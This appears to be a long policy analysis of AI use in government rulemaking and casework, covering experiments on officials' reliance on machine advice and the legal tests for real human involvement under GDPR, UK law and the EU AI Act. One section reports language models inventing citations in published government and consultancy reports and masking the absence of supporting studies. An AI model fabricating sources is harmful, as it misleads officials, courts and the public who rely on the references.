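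The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* makes the best case for using AI to review regulations. The foundation, which favours less regulation, argues that AI could search the whole federal code for duplicate rules and rules that depart from their statutes, and show staff where to focus. It concedes that a court could strike down a final rule full of errors. Searching is a good use of an LLM because a lawyer can check each flagged rule against its statute, and a false alarm wastes only that lawyer's time. DOGE's instructions instead treated the flags as decisions that stood unless someone objected.

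SweetREX does not appear on HUD's public list of its AI uses, and the department did not tell FedScoop whether it had deployed the tool. A person familiar with the documents said that neither the documents nor the official register of rules showed whether HUD had written or repealed anything based on the tool's recommendations. DOGE had aimed to finish by 20 January 2026.

### The argument over reasons

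Few lawyers in this debate want to keep LLMs out of rulemaking altogether. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes treating them like junior staff. Like a good research assistant, a model can review the literature, explain a technical concept, draft arguments against a proposal, improve the prose and pick out the main arguments in public comments. Senior officials have always relied on assistants who make mistakes.

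Ascher argues that an official should not use an output that would take as much effort to verify as to produce. A lawyer can check a model's description of one court case by reading the case, but checking a claim that a rule is consistent with all relevant precedent would require searching the precedents again. The same test applies to the detectors. An official can easily check the claim that bearing failures caused a certain number of derailments last year, but would have to read the comments to check the claim that no commenter raised a serious safety objection.

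Ascher also suggests some precautions:

- Managers should limit the amount of AI text to what staff have time to evaluate.
- Whoever reviews an output should also see the prompt, to notice if the question steered the answer.
- Staff should ask the same question more than once, because differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty.
- Senior staff should give extra review to anything that affects the substance of a rule.

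The first rules out flooding the zone. The third is useful but limited, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

In the earlier article on the Transportation Department, Ascher argues that officials who merely proofread a model's output may break the law even if the rule is sensible. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to consider the relevant factors, respond to comments and explain its decision. If a model does these things and an official only approves the result, the agency arguably has not done them. Ascher calls this argument reasonable but untested. A court might well prefer to check only whether the published reasons make sense, because that doesn't require investigating who wrote what.

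Other critics focus on how hard it is to see inside the models. Lauren McFerran, who directs a technology institute at the AFL-CIO union federation, says in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that a court may be unable to tell what steps led an AI system to its result. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that a model trained on internet forums may give weight to prejudices that the law bars an agency from considering, and that the agency would never know. They want agencies to negotiate for information about how a model was trained, but the usual rules for buying commercial software make this difficult because they treat the government as an ordinary customer.

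Information about a model's training would help an agency choose a model but reveal little about a particular rule, because nobody can trace a sentence about wheel bearings back to a forum post in its training data. Officials' thinking is also opaque, and Goodwin and Salem acknowledge that courts avoid probing it and examine the agency's process instead. A judge can do the same when an official has used AI. If the official has compared 10 miles with 25, has read the engineer's comment and can defend the choice, it matters little that nobody can explain why Gemini phrased the paragraph as it did.

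A more serious difficulty is that AI has made written reasons easy to produce. Courts treat a detailed, coherent explanation as a sign that the agency thought the problem through. This used to be a fair assumption because such an explanation was hard to write without that thought. Drafting it also often exposed flaws in the reasoning. An official who tried to explain why 25 miles was safe might discover while writing that the accident data covered only main lines. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Social workers face the same risk when software drafts their notes.

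Officials who write rules, like Nevada's referees, would benefit from making notes before the model drafts anything. An official could list the options, the evidence for each and the reason for the choice. The model could then look for weaknesses in the notes and expand them into a preamble. The agency could put the dated notes in the public record, so that a court could see that the reasons came before the draft.

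### Sorting consultation responses with Consult

Agencies had help with public comments long before LLMs. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, described to the panel covered by GovExec how contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by category. Software now does this quickly and, in his view, rather effectively.

The UK government has tested an LLM tool, Consult, on a live consultation. The tool comes from the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in the science and technology department. The LLM reads the free-text answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials revise the list, and the model then assigns each answer to the themes that fit it. Officials can see how common each theme is and open the answers assigned to it.

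In the first live test of Consult, the Scottish Government used it to analyse more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. Officials also went through every response themselves. In May 2025 the UK government announced that the software's results were nearly identical to the officials' results, and estimated that wider use could save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth about £20 million.

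Such agreement is good evidence that Consult can report what most people said. If 400 respondents want fillers restricted to clinics, misclassifying 20 of their answers will not change the ranking of that theme. But the model could reach the same overall accuracy while mishandling rare points. One nurse might explain that the proposed rule would accidentally ban a treatment for scars, and if the model filed that answer under "general concerns about regulation", the ranking would look the same. Agreement would also tend to be higher if officials saw the model's labels before choosing their own, so a stricter test would have two teams code the answers without seeing each other's work or the model's.

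The government has since reported a much larger exercise, in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so they cannot have read them all and must have relied on samples or on the themes. This is sensible if the aim is to describe opinion. Officials looking for a single response that exposes a flaw would need another method, such as asking the model to list every response that reports a practical problem or new evidence, and then reading those in full.

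Consult leaves the decision about lip fillers to officials and ministers. A participant in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation* recommended the same division, in which AI may categorise, filter and summarise comments while people evaluate their substance. Sorting and evaluating are hard to separate, because filtering already removes comments that the software classes as unimportant. The Scottish officials could tell if the themes missed something because they had read all the answers. Later officials will have less chance to notice if they rely on the tool instead of reading the answers themselves.

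American agencies also have to be cautious because a court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to a significant comment. Ascher doubts that staff can always validate a summary of thousands of comments without redoing the work. He suggests running the model on past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own, or checking whether it finds comments that staff already consider significant. The second test would detect the problem with the nurse's answer only if someone had already found that answer.

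### Sources that do not exist

Readers of several recent government documents have found citations of nonexistent books, articles and court passages. LLMs are prone to such hallucinations because citations have a predictable form. A model with a search tool can avoid most of these errors, but only if it uses the tool and someone checks the results.

The Australian employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. That reference and others were false, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a case about Robodebt,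 the unlawful welfare debt scheme.

In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. The recommendations may still be sound, since much of the review concerned how the system worked and did not depend on academic literature, but readers can no longer assume that the footnotes show where the ideas came from.

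Deloitte's reviewers and the department's officials presumably read the report before publication. Someone unfamiliar with the subject would have seen nothing odd about a law professor writing a book with that title. Rudge recognised the error because he knew her work, and few reports happen to reach such a reader. A junior employee could also have found it by checking a library catalogue, without knowing anything about welfare law.

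An August 2025 report on the future of education in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited at least 15 sources that journalists and academics could not find. One was a film the National Film Board had never made. The same reference appears in a University of Victoria style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film. The report also recommended teaching pupils and staff to use AI ethically. The provincial government acknowledged possible errors in the citations.

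The evidence that AI produced these references is circumstantial. A model might have reproduced the film from the style guide, which was probably in its training data, but a person could have pasted the example as a template and forgotten to replace it. Fifteen missing sources are harder to explain that way. Either way, nobody had looked up the references. A few months later, journalists found false citations in a C$1.6 million report on health staffing that Deloitte had written for the same province. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, not to write the report.

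The closest American case from 2026 is *Hennepin County*, in which Cooper restated the test for arbitrary decisions. Congress funds programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy and reserves three quarters of the grant money for copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. In June 2026 the health department, HHS, issued funding notices that required every programme to teach "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Two counties and two nonprofits sued.

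Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes how Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, found the errors by looking up each of the seven citations the notices used to support body literacy. Two articles appeared to be completely made up. Three others named real authors and had titles resembling articles those authors had published elsewhere, but the cited journals had never published the work. Talmor reported this in a sworn declaration, and Cooper wrote that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". HHS does not appear to have said whether it used AI, so its use here is an inference from the pattern of errors. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) notes that an HHS report on American health from May 2025 also cited studies that readers could not find.

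Cooper blocked the new policy while the case continues, mainly because he found its conditions vague and poorly explained, and because HHS had not rebutted evidence that abstinence-only programmes are generally ineffective. HHS would probably have lost this round even if all seven citations in the footnotes had been accurate. The ruling therefore leaves open whether invented sources alone would be enough to block an otherwise well-reasoned policy.

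The false citations also appeared where HHS most needed evidence. HHS admitted in its own notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for body literacy education nationwide. If an official had searched for studies and found none, that would have been useful to know, and the department might have tested the idea with the quarter of the money that Congress set aside for new approaches. A model asked for studies supporting body literacy could hide the lack of them by making up citations.

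In Australia, Canada and the United States, people outside the responsible department found the errors after publication. Checking takes little effort relative to the consequences of missing an error. An HHS employee could have checked Talmor's seven citations in just over an hour, at ten minutes each. Software can now do much of this work by searching for each title and flagging those with no match.

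Such a search would find the invented articles but not the misuse of real ones. The plaintiffs tracked down the articles that HHS might have meant. One, which HHS had cited on how adolescents make decisions about sex, was a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. As models invent fewer titles, a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to be misuse of real studies, which an official can find only by reading the studies.

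## Experiments on how officials use machine advice

An official can look up a doubtful citation in minutes, but agencies rarely know how often officials do so, because nobody records the errors they miss. Researchers can measure this in experiments by giving people advice of known accuracy and comparing their results with those of people who had no advice. Older studies mostly used scores and predictions, while newer ones use LLMs.

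### The Dutch experiments

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence about a teacher's performance. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

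This finding concerns only whether people defer more to machines than to other sources, so people who defer too much to any official-looking prediction would produce the same result.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, which means following advice that fits a stereotype and discounting advice that does not. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

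An average correction rate can obscure selective adherence. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 claimants from each of two groups for fraud, and officials clear 70 in one group and 30 in the other. Officials have corrected half the errors overall, but wrongly flagged claimants in the second group are more than twice as likely to remain flagged.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. That is plausible, but they had no results from before the scandal, and civil servants may always have differed from the public in how they treat algorithmic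 advice.

There are also signs of selective adherence outside surveys. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research finding that US judges making pretrial detention decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021) argues that governments rely on human oversight without good evidence that it works. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the policies require people to spot and correct the algorithm's mistakes, which people generally cannot do. Second, requiring human review therefore makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt it and avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

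Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. The EU's data protection supervisor shares part of this concern and warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

De-Arteaga and her co-authors studied the best counterexample, a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, call workers deciding whether to investigate a report of maltreatment have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the score for the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

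A technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real counts, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial disparities at the level the researchers could analyse.

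The workers did not need to know that the software was faulty, because they had heard the call and could check the family's records when a score looked odd. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the result provides little evidence about officials who know a case only from a machine's summary. It does show that experienced staff can correct a system in daily use, which contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Green.

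*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and looks for the conditions that make oversight effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four such conditions. The overseer must be able to change the result (causal power), find out what is going on (epistemic access), stay attentive (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities tried to save some grants but lacked the power to do so. A caseworker with 12 minutes and a one-paragraph summary can change the result but lacks access to the facts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that some errors are harder to detect than others, however capable the overseer.

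These replies narrow Green's claim, but they do not remove the burden of proof. Allegheny's workers caught errors under favourable conditions, so an agency whose officials work under worse conditions cannot assume that its officials would also catch them.

### Food stamp questions with right and wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food stamp programme. The questions were based on errors that auditors find in real cases. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed for clients over 60 but not for younger clients unless they are legally disabled.

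A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. LLMs generated the suggestions, but the researchers chose them in advance and controlled how many were wrong, so each caseworker's chatbot was between 53 and 100 percent accurate. The results therefore remain useful as models improve.

Caseworkers in the control group got 49 percent of the questions right. Those with the worst chatbots (53 to 73 percent accurate) scored 57 percent, those with middling ones (80 to 93 percent) scored 73 percent, and those with the best (96 to 100 percent) scored 76 percent.

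These averages combine the effects of right and wrong advice. To separate them, the researchers looked at the 35 questions, most of them hard, for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% correct | 73% correct | 19% correct |
| The 20 hard ones | 22% correct | 68% correct | 13% correct |
| The 4 easy ones | 75% correct | 85% correct | About two-thirds lower than with no suggestion |

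Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered alone. Caseworkers also rejected much good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of hard questions correctly, when copying its answers would have given them 100 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it the larger problem as chatbots improve.

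The caseworkers made both errors because they could not tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and they did not agree significantly more often with good chatbots than with bad ones. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

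The table also gives a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to be worth using. On the hard questions, caseworkers would do no worse with a chatbot that was right only a sixth of the time than they would alone. On the easy ones, it would have to be right more than 80 percent of the time, though that figure is based on only four questions. The real chatbot that inspired the trial answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On a subset of 89 questions, its accuracy fell from 85 to 76 percent when it had to answer in its own words. A caseworker would probably gain most by using such a tool only when stuck.

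The trial may exaggerate some effects. The researchers picked the most helpful correct suggestions and the most plausible incorrect ones, and asked caseworkers not to look anything up. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, although results were similar without them. Every question also had one correct answer, whereas caseworkers may have to judge matters such as whether a claimant had "good cause" to leave a job.

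Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation that seems to include the same trial, and reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40 percent. This is a relative figure, close to the trial's result, in which accuracy rose 21 percentage points from a base of 49 percent. If the figure comes from this trial, it measures the effect of suggestions that the researchers selected, some of them deliberately wrong, rather than the effect of the live tool. Caseworkers in the trial took about as long with suggestions as without them, a median of 37 seconds per question compared with 38. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot, during which use tended to decline.

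### Colorado's drafts

Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado have tested an LLM that drafts their questions to claimants and employers. If a claimant mentions unsafe staffing in passing, that detail may never become evidence unless the adjudicator asks about it.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts for real past claims from people who had quit their jobs, working with the tool one week and without it the next. Members of the agency's quality assurance team then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing whether the adjudicators had used the tool.

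The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although all eight adjudicators called it useful and half thought it saved time. Adjudicators finished some simple claims faster, but on complex ones any time saved went into editing. Drafts written with the tool contained slightly more questions (an average of 4.3, compared with 3.8 without it), and reviewers did not significantly prefer them.

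Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54 percent of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31 percent. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been better than average, under less pressure, or more careful because they knew they were in a trial. An agency that only compares its new AI drafts with last year's files could easily credit the software with improvements that had other causes.

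Magesh and colleagues found no evidence that adjudicators relied too much or too little on AI drafts. The adjudicators used 22 percent of the drafts unchanged and almost completely replaced only 1 percent. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's originals.

This is encouraging, but it does not show how often adjudicators catch a serious error. The trial included no deliberately flawed drafts, so the 22 percent may include good drafts that needed no editing and bad ones that nobody noticed. An adjudicator can also improve the wording of five questions without realising that a sixth is missing. Adjudicators in the trial were not hurrying to clear a backlog, as they would be in a recession.

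Two adjudicators said that the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated their unaided drafts well below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they had the tool. If this held for more people, claimants would depend less on who handled their case. Two people are too few to rely on, but the finding suggests that a tool can help weaker staff even when it has no effect on average.

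### The arithmetic of review

The number of errors left after review depends on the software and on the people checking it:

errors that survive = error rate × (1 − share caught)

Specialists found that 9 percent of the asylum summaries in a Home Office pilot were flawed. If officials catch 60 percent of flawed summaries at that rate, 360 in every 10,000 cases (3.6 percent) will still contain one. The 60 percent is an assumption, because the Home Office has not published a catch rate.

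The formula doesn't count the errors reviewers make when the output is correct. In the food stamp trial, caseworkers still answered wrongly 27 percent of the time after seeing a correct suggestion. If 9 percent of the suggestions on those 35 questions had been wrong, caseworkers would have got about 32 percent of the answers wrong, roughly 7 points from wrong suggestions and 25 from correct ones they did not follow. They would have got 62 percent wrong without the chatbot and 9 percent wrong by copying it. For questions with a known answer, human review can therefore produce more errors than using the chatbot's answers unreviewed.

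Checking also uses up some of the time the software saves:

net saving = drafting time saved − checking time

Suppose a draft saves an official 30 minutes, and 9 percent of drafts are flawed. The table uses invented but plausible figures for three kinds of check.

| Check | Time | Net saving per case | Flaws caught | Flaws left in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 2 minutes | 28 minutes | 20% | 720 |
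| Compare the main points with the file | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 60% | 360 |
| Compare everything with the file | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 90% | 90 |

Managers can see the net saving every week, while the remaining flaws may surface months later in an appeal, if at all. An agency that has promised its finance department a saving of 28 minutes per case will raise caseloads to match. Officials then no longer have time for even the ten-minute check, and they stop checking without being told to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same process, in which review degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume of cases grows. Research that De-Arteaga and her co-authors review also suggests that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance.

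Moving from the ten-minute check to the full one would take 2,500 extra hours over 10,000 cases and catch 270 more flaws, or about nine hours per flaw. At £30 an hour, each extra flaw would cost about £280 to catch, while an asylum appeal costs around £4,000. The extra checking would pay for itself if one in 14 of those flaws would otherwise have led to an appeal, even before counting the harm to the applicant.

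If only 1 percent of a better model's drafts are flawed, an official may check a hundred files before finding a bad one, and attention is likely to slip. Even if officials then caught only 10 percent of flaws, 90 would remain in 10,000 cases, far fewer than the 360 left with the worse model and more attentive officials. But officials would spend nearly 1,700 hours on ten-minute checks to find ten flaws. The agency could instead give the full check to the 1,000 cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as refusals. If those drafts were flawed at the same rate, officials would find nine flaws in about 420 hours.

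The form of the output also affects checking time. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports a test in which an LLM checked about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. On average, 76 percent of the checks needed no human work, because the result was either right or obviously wrong, as with a misplaced digit. An official can check one field against one document much faster than a paragraph against a 50-page transcript. The saving would still be smaller than 76 percent suggests, since officials can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one until they check.

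### Remedies for over-reliance

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is to have officials commit to a view before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a review of earlier research, reports that this works. The finding supports having Nevada's referees write a short note before they read a draft. If the note takes five minutes, it reduces the net time saved by that amount, so an agency under pressure may drop it first. Officials also need access to the evidence, because a caseworker who forms a first view from the AI's own summary has already been influenced by the AI.

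Explanations are a less reliable way to reduce over-reliance. According to the same review, they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but they can also increase it. If a chatbot's answer is that a client can deduct travel costs because she is over 60, a caseworker can check that reason against one line of the rules. If a model labels an asylum applicant's account inconsistent, its explanation may be equally clear, but checking it could mean reading the whole interview, so the explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

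Citations should help where they make advice easier to check. Gosciak and her co-authors recommend quoting policy documents word for word, but the earlier research they cite found only that citations increase people's reported trust. They are still studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. More trust would help with the good suggestions that caseworkers ignored, but it could make the bad ones more harmful unless people open the source.

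Gosciak and her co-authors report limited evidence that warnings work, and a risk that they also make people distrust accurate advice. Confidence scores can fail when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

Some evidence supports making people answer for their decisions. The research reviewed in the Allegheny study found that social accountability reduces automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that affect how strong the bias is. An official who expects to explain a refusal to the applicant in person has more reason to open the transcript than one whose name appears on a form letter.

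An agency could measure its catch rate directly by planting known errors in 100 drafts, counting how many officials find, and correcting the rest before anything goes out. If officials found 60, the true rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes using known-wrong cases in training, but does not test whether this makes overseers better at finding real errors. Officials who know that some drafts contain planted errors may read more carefully, or may learn to spot the kinds of errors that trainers tend to plant.

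Audit samples measure how many flaws officials miss. If specialists find flaws in 9 percent of raw drafts and 3.6 percent of signed files, officials are catching about 60 percent, provided the specialists apply the same standard to both. Managers would then have the column of the table they normally do not see. The agency should also break the results down by ethnicity, nationality and sex, because the total would not reveal selective adherence.

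### Loss of skill

An official who stops doing a task may become worse at checking it. Green mentions skill decay as one problem with asking people to oversee automation. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that automation bias can undermine competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves. In recent work on LLMs cited in *Trusting the Tool*, people who had fluent help believed they understood the material well but learned the least.

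This would be especially a problem for new staff. Colorado's adjudicators told the researchers that learning to write good questions takes a long time, and many had built up their own collections of questions over the years. The two who gained most from the tool might have been picking up new topics from it, or might have returned to their old standard as soon as they stopped using it. The trial was too short to show which, but if adjudicators kept alternating between weeks with and without the tool for a year, the agency could see whether their unaided drafts were getting better or worse.

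Losing skill could also make officials worse at reviewing what the tool writes. A 60 percent catch rate measured at launch comes from reviewers who spent years writing the documents themselves. Their replacements may never have written one, and could catch fewer flaws even if they are just as conscientious. Regular weeks without the tool would keep officials in practice but use up some of the time it saves.

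## Legal tests for real human involvement

Under European and British data protection law, the test is whether a person took a real part in the decision, not whether their review improved it. An official who catches only one in five of an AI's errors may therefore still count as the person who made the decision. If the decision counts as automated instead, the applicant has extra rights or the decision is unlawful.

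### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, "solely" would let an agency escape the rule by having someone press a button. British and EU regulators objected to this early on. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), they advised that reviewers must check a system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it.

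The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

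The CJEU listed three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that the score played "a determining role", so calculating it was already a decision. No person had taken part in the calculation, so the bank employee's involvement did not affect whether the decision was "solely" automated.

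The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Article 22's prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A public agency would normally have to rely on the second. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, which appears in most asylum files and many benefit claims.

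### Whether a draft or a summary can be the decision

Ruth Boardman, a privacy lawyer, reads the ruling broadly in the title of her article, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. On that reading, an LLM's draft refusal of a benefit seems to qualify as an automated decision more clearly than SCHUFA's score did. The bank still had to draw a conclusion from the score, while the draft already contains the conclusion and the reasons. An agency that called the draft "preparatory" would be repeating the argument that the CJEU rejected.

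There are three arguments against extending the ruling this far:

- SCHUFA was profiling people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them. A summary that repeats an applicant's account of an arrest does neither.
- A poor score nearly always led to a refusal. Most summaries do not point to any particular outcome.
- The gap in protection arose because one company calculated the score and another used it. An agency that runs its own software can explain both the output and the decision.

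The first two arguments are good for summaries but weak for drafts, because a draft that finds a claimant ineligible both evaluates the person and points to an outcome. The third argument is weaker in practice than in theory, because an agency that refuses to release its prompt, as the Home Office does, leaves the applicant about as badly informed as OQ was.

Article 22 therefore probably covers a draft ruling that officials nearly always adopt. It probably does not cover a neutral summary, even one that omits the fact the case depends on. A summary that calls an account "inconsistent" is a borderline case.

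The ruling applies where the next party "draws strongly" on the output, but Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. Nobody knows what rate of agreement counts as "nearly always", and even a high rate is ambiguous, because officials may accept 39 drafts out of 40 after reading each file or without opening any. Accurate drafts would not settle whether officials draw strongly on them either, since the CJEU did not ask whether SCHUFA's scores were right. An agency could find out how much its officials rely on the drafts by withholding them in a random sample of cases, as Copenhagen did with its alerts.

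EU governments may yet change the GDPR. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that they were still negotiating amendments in April 2026.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

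Because human involvement must be "meaningful", an official who only presses a button does not count, but an organisation that fails this test now faces fewer restrictions. The old law banned most automated decisions. The new one allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it. Automated decisions that use sensitive data are still banned unless the person explicitly consents, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The test therefore still matters a great deal for asylum and disability claims.

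Parliament chose a looser rule for the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the restrictions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" the decision. The Dutch grant officers who only pressed a button would have met that standard. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also decide by regulation whether a particular kind of case involves a person meaningfully. A government could use this power to require a proper reading of the file, or to declare that signing a draft is enough.

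The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives its view of the ordinary test in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
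- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects real human involvement in every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did.

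The fifth criterion is the most important for AI summaries, and it is ambiguous. If the decision was based on the summary, a caseworker who read it has arguably considered the relevant data, but if the decision was based on the interview, the caseworker has to read the transcript. The second reading is more sensible because under the first, software would determine the evidence against which a regulator judges the official. The legal opinion on the Home Office's tools reached a similar result through the general duty to consider all material evidence.

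A later appeal does not make up for a lack of human involvement in the original decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision, from human intervention, a review that someone can request afterwards.

Many organisations have yet to apply the test consistently, according to evidence cited in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). The ICO opened its guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and that the ICO plans to use the guidance in preparing it. The CJEU decided SCHUFA after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion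 reached after analysis that may influence what someone does, which is broad enough to include some AI drafts.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose, and its strictest rules for public services apply to those it classes as high-risk. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include classifying emergency calls or prioritising the response, assessing eligibility for essential benefits, and helping authorities examine asylum claims. The annex does not list drafting regulations or sorting public comments.

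Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system does not stop being high-risk just because a person reviews its work or makes the final decision. A supplier can claim an exemption if the system only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment, provided it does not profile people. Suppliers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the guidelines give examples of what the Commission would and would not exempt.

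| Area | High-risk | Exempt or outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Listening to a live call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advising the call-taker | Transcribing a call and picking out keywords without classifying it |
| Benefits | Recommending whether to grant a claim; answering a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim | Summarising medical reports that the caseworker must review; summarising a conversation if the caseworker was present and can check the result |
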